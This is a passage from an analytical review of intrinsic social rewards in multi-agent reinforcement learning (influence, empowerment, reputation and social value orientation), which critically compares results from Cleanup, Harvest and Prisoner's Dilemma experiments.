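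For most of training, groups with the influence reward had a significantly higher collective return than groups whose message policy learned from extrinsic reward alone. Their symbols also corresponded more consistently to what the sender was doing. In the control groups, one agent's symbol had almost no relation to another's next action. With the influence reward, the relation was strong, but only at moments of high influence. An agent's influence was above its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps, so receivers acted on messages only occasionally.

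Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. However, the correlation in Harvest accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward. The correlations could also arise because agents that learn better in general both make more use of messages and collect more apples.

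### A learned model of the other agents

Reading other agents' policies is as unrealistic as reading their rewards, so in the third experiment each agent trained a network to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. To estimate its influence, the agent used this network to predict how the others would have responded if it had acted differently. Because the estimate measured influence on the others' actions at the next step, every agent could now both influence others and respond to them.

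An agent earned the influence reward only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about hidden agents were less accurate. This may also have encouraged agents to stay close together. Learning to predict others could itself improve an agent's policy, so a control group trained the same network but received no influence reward. This group did better than ordinary selfish agents but worse than agents with the influence reward.

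The table shows the collective return at the end of training. The scores for inequity aversion come from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Jaques and colleagues emphasise that influence agents beat the earlier inequity aversion scores without seeing anyone's reward. But no version beat them in both games. The first two versions did so only in Harvest, and the learned model, the most realistic version, did so only in Cleanup. A designer who had to choose a version before knowing the game could not count on beating inequity aversion.

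Jaques and colleagues also excluded runs from the Harvest scores if one agent never learned to collect apples. With one fewer harvester in the orchard, the collective return became very high, and Jaques and colleagues removed these runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done, because they did not reflect cooperation. Influence agents still scored higher than the control groups when the collective return was multiplied by equality, and when the comparison covered the five best settings instead of only the best one.

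They also trained agents that received a share of everyone else's reward. This raised the collective return in both games, but in every Cleanup run that scored above 20 points, at least one agent failed to earn a positive return.

### Influence without cooperation

The influence formula contains no term for what the other agent earns. Suppose that in the orchard example, agent j avoids agent i instead of following it. Agent j goes to the orchard with probability 0.1 if agent i walks there and 0.7 if agent i stands still. Agent i's influence rewards are still 0.23 and 0.18, so it earns as much for driving agent j away from food as for leading it there.

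In a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other's choice, so the influence reward is zero and defection still dominates. If the second player instead sees the first player's choice and copies it, a first player that cooperates half the time earns an influence reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever action it takes. If the first player cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns only 0.11, while defecting earns 2.30 because it is the rarer choice. The influence reward then discourages steady cooperation, although the extrinsic reward may still outweigh it.

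Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in a non-cooperative way, and say the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two rewards. They defend the method by arguing that coordination requires influence, as when two agents move an object together, and that cooperation increased in two games where it is hard to learn. The first point shows only that influence is necessary for coordination, and the second is limited to those two games.

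They argue that messages avoid the problem. A receiver can ignore a message, and since its acting policy learns only from extrinsic reward, it will learn to respond only if the message helps it earn more of that reward. A sender can therefore gain influence only by sending useful messages, and one that misled others would lose its influence over time.

Jaques and colleagues point out that this last step depends on repeated meetings. In a single encounter, a receiver cannot learn that a sender is unreliable. The receiver must also still be learning, because an agent with a fixed policy would keep responding to a symbol after its meaning had changed.

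The argument shows that messages should benefit the agents that act on them, but even a reliable message may not help the group, because in a social dilemma what benefits one agent can harm the rest. In Harvest, for example, a message that reveals the last apples in a patch lets a selfish receiver eat them before anyone else does.

### Later tests of the influence reward

Later studies found much smaller benefits. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) compared several methods with five agents in both games, tuning the settings for each method. They used the learned-model version of the influence reward and gave it to all agents for influencing those in view. In Cleanup, influence agents did only slightly better than selfish ones and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, whether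 or not they involve other agents. Groups with a social value orientation, whose agents could see one another's rewards, did better. In Harvest, most methods performed similarly.

Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most one million steps, partly because of limited resources. Jaques and colleagues had taken between 20 million and 350 million steps just to raise the influence reward to its full weight. The newer results therefore show that rewarding influence does not quickly produce cooperation, but not that it fails with long training. Xiang and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and evaluated each method over only five test episodes.

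Heemskerk's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), also used PPO in the two games and combined influence-type rewards with curiosity. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results, but did not tune the settings. PPO failed in Harvest even without such rewards, which made it hard to detect any benefit there.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) included influence agents as a baseline for their own method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. Over five runs, these agents hardly improved the collective return in Coins or in a version of Cleanup with a map of only 8 by 8 squares. This version of Cleanup had no cleaning beam, so agents had to walk onto waste to remove it. It is a harder task than the original, and researchers may tune a baseline less than their own method.

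None of these tests repeats the original experiment. The public code for the games includes the learned-model agent. However, its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, gives results only for untuned PPO and states that the original learning algorithm is untested. The original gains may therefore be real, but they have not carried over to other algorithms, shorter training or modified games. Designers have little reason to expect the reward to work without extensive tuning.

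### Rewarding useful influence

Several later methods change what counts as influence. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) rewards agents for reaching situations in which their actions can affect what happens to others next. For example, a robot can affect another robot when it is nearby and in the other's path, but not when it is far away. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity to help groups explore. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) directs several agents' influence towards the same important parts of the environment.

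These changes can help agents find ways to affect one another, but they do not ensure that the effects are good. *MAGIC* (2026) addresses this more directly. It uses a learned model to predict what would happen to an agent's teammates after its actual action and after an alternative, then filters the difference through an estimate of whether the action was good for the team. However, the filter requires a team reward, and in a social dilemma each agent has only its own reward. Du and colleagues likewise studied fully cooperative tasks, in which all agents receive the same reward.

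Another option is to measure influence on returns instead of actions. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) compares the expected return after an agent's actual action with the average expected return across the actions it might have taken. Unlike the original influence reward, this measure distinguishes help from harm.

Kong and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide how much reward an agent should give to each of the others. Each agent estimates how much better another agent's action was for it than the action it expected, and gives that agent a larger share of its reward when the difference is larger. In one four-agent Cleanup run, a single agent did all the cleaning and received no extrinsic reward, but the other three gave it more than they gave one another. Counting these gifts, equality was about 0.80, compared with 0.50 for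 agents trained on the group's total reward, but the collective return was lower. Unlike the influence reward, this reward comes from the agent that benefits, so harmful influence is not rewarded.

### Rewards for being influenced

The argument that messages must help their receivers assumes that receivers act only for extrinsic reward. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) studied agents that were also rewarded for being influenced. Two agents moved around a circle, and each received a signal whenever it crossed the other agent, a fixed object or a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a set distance. The signal was the same in each case, so an agent could tell what it had met only from how the signals responded to its own movements.

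Each agent earned one reward when the mutual information between its movements and the signals that followed them increased, and another when the signals it received became more closely related to its later movements. With both rewards, agents spent most of their time interacting with each other rather than with the object or the shadow. Agents rewarded only for curiosity showed no such preference. Removing the reward for being influenced made little difference, because the agents took turns influencing each other.

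That reward did matter when the agents had different interests. In a further test, one agent received a private cue at the start of each episode. It earned 1 point for every step the other agent spent in the correct half of the circle and lost 1 point for every step in the wrong half. The other agent earned no extrinsic reward wherever it went. It did not cooperate without the intrinsic rewards, but when both were used, the informed agent learned to steer it by offering or withholding interaction. Steering worked less well when the agents were rewarded only for influencing others.

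Fernando and colleagues present this as a way to make cooperation possible when only one side gains from the task. Such an agent could also be exploited, because interaction was enough to make it work for another agent's points. The two agents had learned together, and Fernando and colleagues do not expect the agents' policies to work with new partners.

### Control over one's own future or another's

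An influence reward is related to empowerment, an older intrinsic motivation that measures how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent can reliably reach four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is ln 4, and if it can reach only one, its empowerment is zero. More generally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions U and what it later observes, Y:

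E(x) = max I(Y; U | x),

where x is the current state and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what an agent could do, whereas the influence reward depends on how others respond to what it does.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended the empowerment measure to groups. They treat the other agents' actions as noise that reduces an agent's control over its own future. An egoistic agent acts to increase its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent acts to increase that of another agent chosen by the designer. At each step, the program uses the known equations of motion to approximate every agent's empowerment and select actions, so the agents do not learn by trial and error. Because there is no extrinsic reward, the experiments show how groups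 organise themselves, not whether they solve social dilemmas.

In one experiment, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic cord connected the tips. Each agent's empowerment measured its control over its own pendulum's angle. When both agents were egoistic, the outcome depended on their relative strength. A much stronger agent held its pendulum upright and used the cord to restrict the weaker one. Agents of similar strength could cooperate to bring both pendulums upright, but each usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner.

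Shah and colleagues then made the right agent altruistic towards the left one. The left agent could now reach the upright position at strengths that had been too low when both agents were egoistic. The stronger the right agent was, the more it could help. Under the influence reward, by contrast, a strong agent could gain as much by holding its partner down as by lifting it, if both changed the partner's actions equally.

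But giving another agent more control does not always help the group. In Harvest, an altruistic agent of this kind might help a partner reach more apples even if the partner harvests them unsustainably. The designer also has to decide which agents receive the help.

A second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up heading the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own direction. Egoistic agents formed two streams moving in opposite directions, which preserved more individual control. In a flock of 100, 99 agents acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader moved against the rest, which aligned with one another and gave up much of their freedom to choose a direction.

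## Reputation rewards and the comparison with human groups

A reputation is a judgement of whether an agent's effect on others is good or bad, which an influence reward does not take into account. Reputation can change a learning agent's behaviour in two ways. Other agents can use it as information and stop helping an agent that exploits others, but this works only if they learn to respond to it. The designer can also make the agent's reward depend on its reputation, so that the agent gains from a good reputation even if no other agent treats it differently.

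### Learners with a public record

An agent may give up some reward to help a stranger because others will hear of it and help the agent later. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether independent learners would discover it. In each round, ten agents formed random pairs and played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner b points. In most experiments b was 5, so two cooperators got 4 each, two defectors got 0, and a lone cooperator lost 1 and its partner gained 5. Each agent had a public label, good or bad.

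After every round, a social norm updated the labels. A norm is a rule that sets an agent's new label from what it did and its partner's label. Each of the four combinations of action and partner's label can lead to either new label, so there are 16 possible norms. The table shows four of them.

| What the agent did | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image Score | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
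| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever does well, predict up to 70% or 75% cooperation under Stern Judging when b is 5. The reinforcement learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study cooperated barely more under this norm than under one that labels everyone bad. Even when b was 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

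They failed because defection is still an equilibrium. If partners help only agents with a good label, an agent that gives up 1 point to keep its label gets 5 points in return. But if everyone ignores the labels and defects, a good label earns nothing. The record therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. Agents that start from random behaviour learn that defecting saves a point long before the labels mean anything.

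Two changes helped. One was to add fixed agents that always cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Two of these among ten agents were enough for the other eight to learn to cooperate reliably. The other was an intrinsic reward for what Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection. Part of an agent's reward was the payoff it would have got by playing against a copy of itself:

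uᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + wsᵢ,

where sᵢ is the payoff against the copy. For an agent that treats all partners alike, cooperating lowers rᵢ by 1 and raises sᵢ from 0 to 4, so it pays whenever w is above 0.2. This formula contains no term for the agent's own label. The study therefore shows that information alone failed in this game and that changing the reward helped, but it doesn't test a desire for a good reputation.

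Introspection raised cooperation to 75% at most, because the labels have no built-in meaning. Some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0, so they kept defecting against each other. The fixed agents settled which label counted as good. Combined with introspection, a share of only 5% fixed agents produced at least 90% cooperation. (The paper is inconsistent about the best weight for introspection, so the percentages are more useful than the setting.)

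The problem became harder when agents also had to learn the norm. A randomly chosen third agent labelled each pair and got no reward for judging well. With half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. With introspection added, they cooperated 80% of the time and usually settled on Image Score, the simplest of the useful norms.

### A penalty for cleaning less than the group

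In their 2025 study of reputation, Hughes and colleagues built the motive directly into the reward. Their agents play Cleanup and learn from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(c̄ − cᵢ, 0) − β max(cᵢ − c̄, 0),

where cᵢ is the agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The form copies inequity aversion but compares work instead of rewards. Recent cleaning is a trace too: each cleaning action adds 1 and, at a fading factor of 0.97, loses half its weight in about 23 steps.

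Each agent has its own weights, with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent whose total is 1 below the average loses more per step than it would gain from two apples, while an agent whose total is 1 above the average loses about a fifteenth as much. Hughes and colleagues base the larger penalty on competitive altruism, the theory that people try to appear more generous than their peers because this makes them attractive partners. The smaller penalty represents a dislike of being exploited by free-riders.

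An agent avoids both penalties by matching the average exactly, so the formula doesn't reward it for being the most generous. When nobody cleans, every agent is at the average and none is penalised, so cleaning has to start by chance. Once one agent cleans, the average rises and the others start to lose reward for staying in the orchard.

### People and agents in the same game

Most intrinsic rewards are difficult to test on people because an experimenter cannot switch a person's sense of fairness on and off, but an experimenter can control what each participant sees. Hughes and colleagues recruited 120 people, mostly in their early twenties, to play Cleanup in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes under each of two conditions, and half of the groups started with each condition. Episodes lasted about two minutes, and players earned money for their points.

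In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players had the same colour, and players saw only their own bar. Players faced a dilemma because a free-rider among four contributors collected 466 apples on average, while players in groups where all five contributed collected 372 each.

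For the comparison, Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents per condition, each on 100 million steps of play with changing partners. The anonymous agents received contribution data with heavy noise added. After training, the agents stopped learning and played seven episodes in 24 groups of five.

| Average per group | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
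|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The human game had longer episodes and faster-growing apples, so only the differences between conditions are comparable. Both people and agents cleaned and earned more when they were identifiable, and all eight differences in the table are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Identifiability had a much larger effect on the agents, increasing their cleaning by 41% and their return by 78%, compared with 18% and 25% for people.

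The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if the players rotate so that all four others go before anyone returns. The territoriality score is 0 if the players clean the same areas and 1 if each has a separate area. In both comparisons, identifiable groups scored higher on turn-taking and lower on territoriality, and groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more. Turn-taking accounted statistically for 47% of the effect of identifiability on the agents' return and 29% of the effect on people's.

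Hughes and colleagues conclude that both people and agents solved the game by taking turns. The evidence is strong for the agents but weak for people. If a randomly chosen member of the group made each trip to the river, the expected score would be about 0.59. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above this, whereas the people scored 0.62 and 0.58. The people's scores show that the work rarely fell to one person, but they hardly suggest an organised rotation.

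The agents can probably discover turn-taking more easily than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer, so the others can learn to treat its return as a cue to go and clean. To discover territories, five agents moving at random would have to stay in five separate parts of the river long enough to benefit, which hardly ever happens.

### What the match supports

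*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the study, used the same data and formula but drew stronger conclusions. It said the model accurately predicted human behaviour and attributed the turn-taking in human groups to a motivation for reputation. Hughes and colleagues (2025) still reported that the model captured people's turn-taking, but they put most weight on two regularities that it reproduces: people cooperate when they can track one another's contributions, and cooperate less when they can't. They accepted that another model might also reproduce these regularities and that people may have had other motives.

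This caution is justified because the agents' response to anonymity follows almost directly from the design. An agent calculates its penalty from the contribution data, so adding noise to the data also corrupts the reward. Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity would not affect inequity-averse agents because their penalty depends on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. But the reputation penalty doesn't depend on identities either, only on the group's average cleaning. Inequity-averse agents might also cooperate less if their information about rewards were noisy.

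In the human experiment, players in the anonymous condition lost both the colours and the bars showing others' contributions, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to being recognisable or to seeing how much the others cleaned. There is some evidence that players cared about their reputation. When asked on a seven-point scale how much they cared what others thought of their cleaning, they averaged 4.0 for the identifiable condition and 1.8 for the anonymous one. Anonymous groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones, although the paper says that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation.

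The designer also tells the agents what counts as a contribution. An agent's reputation depends only on cleaning, and every agent receives a measure of it. The human players worked out what counted from a tutorial and from playing the game. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes a shared norm of cleaning and does not explain how a group would arrive at one.

After training, the penalty was small compared with the reward from apples. It can never be positive, so agents cannot gain by cleaning for its own sake. Hughes and colleagues therefore interpret it as a nudge during learning rather than a taste for altruism. In their view, it helps the group discover cleaning by leading it to try policies it would otherwise miss.

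However, the penalty may be small because the agents have learned to avoid it, just as a town may collect few speeding fines because drivers keep to the limit. An agent that stopped cleaning would fall below the average and start losing reward again. The study didn't test whether the penalty only guides exploration, which would require removing it after training and letting the agents continue to learn. Without the penalty, the agents might well stop cleaning, since a free-rider in Cleanup earns more than a cleaner.

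The exploration account is also hard to apply to the human groups. Their returns did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, so they seem to have started with most of the cooperation that the agents needed millions of steps to learn. The match between agents and humans therefore covers only how groups behave after learning.

### Agents that learn to rate each other

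In Cleanup, the designer decides what earns a good reputation. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the agents decide. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), places 400 agents on a grid where each plays a social dilemma with its four neighbours. One network chooses whether to cooperate, and a second gives each neighbour a rating between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation Pᵢ is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it learns from

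uᵢ = (k + (1 − k)Pᵢ)rᵢ,

where k is the share of the extrinsic reward that it keeps whatever its reputation.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. Suppose exploiting a cooperator gives 1.3 and k is 0.5. A defector with a perfect reputation gets 1.3 from each cooperating neighbour, but once its reputation falls to zero it gets 0.65, less than the 1 it would get if it cooperated and had a good reputation.

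The rating network learns from how its ratings change the neighbour's later behaviour and, in turn, the rater's own payoffs, much like the incentive networks of Yang and colleagues. Raters also receive a penalty for disagreeing with others about the same agent. A small penalty worked best. In the harshest dilemma tested, giving agreement as much weight as payoffs led to the least cooperation.

Ren and colleagues trained agents that could see the ratings but whose rewards did not depend on them. This separated the effect of seeing the ratings from the effect of being rewarded based on them. The table shows how often agents cooperated in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

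| Agents | Exploiter gets 1.1, victim −0.1 | Exploiter gets 1.3, victim −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Ratings as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Ratings also affect reward | 100% | 98% |

Information alone was thus almost enough when defecting gained little, but in the harsher game agents also needed a motive. In LR2 groups, cooperation first declined because the ratings meant nothing yet. Cooperators survived in clusters, where they mostly met one another, and these clusters spread as the agents learned to rate defectors close to zero. The grid therefore contributed to the result, and a population with random partners might not have recovered.

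*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the formula: because reputation multiplies the reward, it also multiplies losses. In the harsher game with k = 0.5, a cooperator surrounded by four defectors loses 1.2 points if its reputation is perfect but only 0.6 if its reputation is zero. The larger loss for agents with good reputations discourages agents from cooperating first. Adding a reputation bonus to the reward instead of multiplying would avoid this.

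### When information is enough

Learners with a public record do not always need a reputation reward to cooperate, despite the failure of the 2021 learners. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 Q-learners in a similar game, with random partners and a central norm. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, the population learned to cooperate without any intrinsic reward. Under Image Score, Shunning and a norm that labels everyone bad, it collapsed into defection.

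An agent that refuses to help a bad partner keeps its good reputation under the two successful norms, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but loses it under the others, including Image Score. Cooperation spread suddenly once enough agents had learned to help only good partners, and Stern Judging needed fewer such agents than Simple Standing.

Chiva Gil found that the outcome also depended on the learning algorithm and on what the agents observed. It helped if updates were partly random and if the learning rate depended on how often an agent had tried an action. These agents saw their own label as well as their partner's. Seeing their own label probably matters because a Q-learner values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. If an agent can see that it has a good label, it can learn that this situation is worth more. An agent that sees only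 the next random partner's label can't learn this.

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, also found that Q-learners cooperated when given only a public record and Stern Judging. This may be because each pair played 200 rounds in a row, so an agent that defected soon faced the consequences from the same partner, without relying on strangers to act on its label. These Q-learners also took random actions a tenth as often as the earlier ones. The paper suggests instead that its game was more forgiving because mutual cooperation earned a reward only slightly higher than mutual defection. That explanation is less likely, because the paper's main dilemma is equivalent to the 2021 game with b = 3. Cooperation is less worthwhile there than at b = 5, where the earlier learners failed.

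Song and colleagues developed COOPER, an alternative to reputation rewards. Each agent uses its own game payoffs to learn both how to rate others and how to use the ratings. In groups of ten, these agents cooperated more than LR2 agents in a game where helping lowered an agent's payoff by 0.1 and raised its partner's by 0.5. Cooperation failed completely when agents based their ratings only on gossip and not on their own encounters.

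COOPER includes a term that pulls each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average, so some of its social pressure is designed. The trained agents also value a good reputation only for what it brings them. In a mixed population, one agent learned to cooperate slightly less with partners that always cooperated, while still helping them often enough to protect its reputation.

A record can also affect whom agents learn from. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports that reputation promoted cooperation by changing how agents took in social information during learning, without directly rewarding cooperative acts.

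### When agents are unsure what game they are in

All of these rewards assume that cooperating is good for the group. Orzan and colleagues studied agents that can't be sure of this. Two agents each have 4 coins and decide whether to contribute them. The program multiplies the contributions by a factor f and splits the result equally. If f is 0.5, two contributors end up with 2 coins each instead of 4. If f is 1.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if f is 3.5, contributing is best for each agent whatever the other does.

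The agents trained on values of f between 0.5 and 3.5, but in the main experiment they saw f only with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, so an agent in the wasteful game would see a value above 1 about 40% of the time. The intrinsic reward was the introspection reward from the 2021 study, with a weight of 0.9. The table shows how often deep Q-learners contributed, averaged over 20 runs.

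| Condition | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of f | 0% | 78% | 98% |
| Noisy value of f | 9% | 16% | 40% |
| Noisy, with public record | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| Noisy, with introspection | 31% | 45% | 78% |
| Noisy, with both | 30% | 49% | 83% |

Noise made agents much less willing to contribute, even when contributing was in their own interest. The public record and the introspection reward each reversed part of this drop, and introspection reversed more of it. But both also increased contributions in the wasteful game, where introspection raised them from 9% to 31%. A reward that makes agents more cooperative in general will also make them cooperate when cooperation harms everyone, unless they can recognise such cases.

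### How far a reputation spreads

In the studies with public labels, everyone learns an agent's reputation at once. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far a reputation spreads. Each agent forms opinions of others from what it sees, on a scale from −1 to 1, then averages them with the opinions of agents within a set distance. An agent's reputation is a recent average of all opinions about it, and the program adds this number to the agent's reward at every step.

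Their Prisoner's Dilemma randomly divides 15 agents into groups of five each round. Defecting always earns an agent 1 point more per round than cooperating. If the others cooperate, a steady cooperator gets 2 points plus a reputation near 1, while a steady defector gets 3 points plus a reputation near −1. With the reputation term, cooperating is worth about 3 and defecting about 2. As these totals would suggest, the agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds. How far opinions spread made little difference.

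In Harvest with ten agents, Wu and Silva define bad behaviour as eating one of the last two apples in view, being seen where no apples are left, or firing at an agent in good standing. Sparing one of the last apples earns a good opinion. Agents with reputations averaged more than 110 apples each and fired at one another less than selfish learners, who averaged about 50 apples.

These experiments can't separate the effects of information and motive, because the selfish learners had neither. The reward for reputation was also large. If episodes lasted the usual 1,000 steps, an agent with 110 apples earned 0.11 points per step from eating, while a perfect reputation added 1 point per step. Unlike the Cleanup agents, which could only avoid a penalty, these agents may have gained most of their reward from being well regarded. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also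 found that cooperation rose steadily with the weight on reputation. The effect was stronger when agents gave future rewards more weight and weaker when they learned quickly.

In Harvest, sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest return and the most sustainable harvesting, but the least equality. An agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population, since firing at it carried no penalty. It may then have spent too much time out of the game to have much chance of improving its reputation. When agents shared opinions only with those nearby, the group kept most of the gains without this loss of equality. All of the agents shared their opinions honestly, but Wu and Silva note that self-interested agents might spread false ratings of their competitors.

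## Mixed populations and changed conditions

In most experiments with social rewards, all the agents have the same kind of reward, train together, and play the same game with the same partners throughout. Outside a laboratory, an agent would meet partners with other motives, and the things it collects would change in value. Researchers who call cooperation "stable" or "robust" may mean any of four things.

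- Training has settled: the agents are still learning, but their behaviour no longer changes much.
- The group resists selfish newcomers: when an agent that learns only from its own extrinsic reward joins, cooperation continues and the newcomer doesn't gain by free-riding.
- The agents' policies transfer to unfamiliar partners that they never met in training.
- Cooperation tolerates changed rewards, for instance when every apple becomes worth twice as much.

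A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. Agents that have settled into cleaning the river may keep cleaning it for any free-rider, and agents averse to being ahead can be exploited in this way. A flat learning curve is the weakest evidence, because agents may still discover a way to overharvest, as they did in the original Harvest. Changing what agents can observe can matter as much as changing their partners. Agents using the fairest method that Mohamed and colleagues found in Cleanup collected nothing when retrained with a partial view of the map.

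### Populations with different target angles

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the members of a population different social value orientations. An agent's reward angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r),

where r is the agent's own reward and r̄ the average reward of the others, both smoothed over time. The angle is 45° when the others earn as much as the agent on average, and 75° when they earn 3.7 times as much. Each agent has a target angle θ*, its social value orientation, and learns from

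u = r − w|θ* − θ|.

Suppose each agent eats one apple every ten steps, so each earns 0.1 points per step and the angle is 45°. An agent with a target of 75° is then 30° (0.52 radians) away from it. With w = 0.2, it loses about 0.10 points per step, about as much as it earns from apples. It can reduce the loss by eating less or by helping the others eat more.

The formula has some odd consequences. An agent with a target of 0° counts as selfish, but it loses reward whenever the others earn anything, so it is closer to a competitive agent than to one that ignores the others. An agent with a target of 45° meets its target when everyone earns the same, however little that is.

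McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five to play each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. In each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of three target angles. They also trained 80 varied populations, whose targets they drew at random around averages from 15° to 75° with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows collective returns, with the standard deviation between populations after the ± sign.

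| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 ± 101.7 | 0.90 | −9.9 ± 11.7 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 ± 52.4 | 0.97 | 1.1 ± 2.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,552.7 ± 248.2 | 0.29 | 563.8 ± 235.2 | 0.41 |
| Varied | 15° | 553.4 ± 574.6 | 0.90 | −0.1 ± 5.7 | 0.34 |
| Varied | 30° | 658.7 ± 107.1 | 0.94 | 2.0 ± 2.4 | 0.40 |
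| Varied | 45° | 764.1 ± 236.3 | 0.95 | 6.3 ± 7.1 | 0.38 |
| Varied | 60° | 860.9 ± 121.5 | 0.91 | 318.5 ± 335.0 | 0.64 |
| Varied | 75° | 1,167.9 ± 232.6 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 ± 560.6 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch, while the varied populations averaging 75° did best in Cleanup, by a factor of more than three. These returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives roughly the median returns in the paper. The best Cleanup populations therefore earned about 65 points per agent per episode. Results also varied widely between runs. At an average of 60° in Cleanup, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so some populations cooperated and others hardly did.

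Among the uniform altruists, a small minority received most of the reward. An equality of 0.29 would result if 29% of the agents split all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. Each agent's engineered reward favours the others getting the apples, so most agents held back or cleaned, and a few specialised in eating. McKee and colleagues point out that such specialists keep to their roles whoever they play with. If nine of the 30 agents did all the eating, about one randomly drawn group in seven would contain none of them.

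### Variety or a higher average

McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps. Their main evidence is the median agent's return, which was higher in varied than in uniform populations in both HarvestPatch (27.8 against 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 against 4.2). But the two kinds of population had only one average target in common, 45°. At that average, both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup, and the difference in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between runs. No uniform population had a target of 75°, the average at which the varied ones did best.

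A better check compares the varied populations with each other to see whether more widely spread targets gave better results. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median return when the average target was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Cleanup, where varied populations had a large lead, the same test showed no clear effect (p = 0.30).

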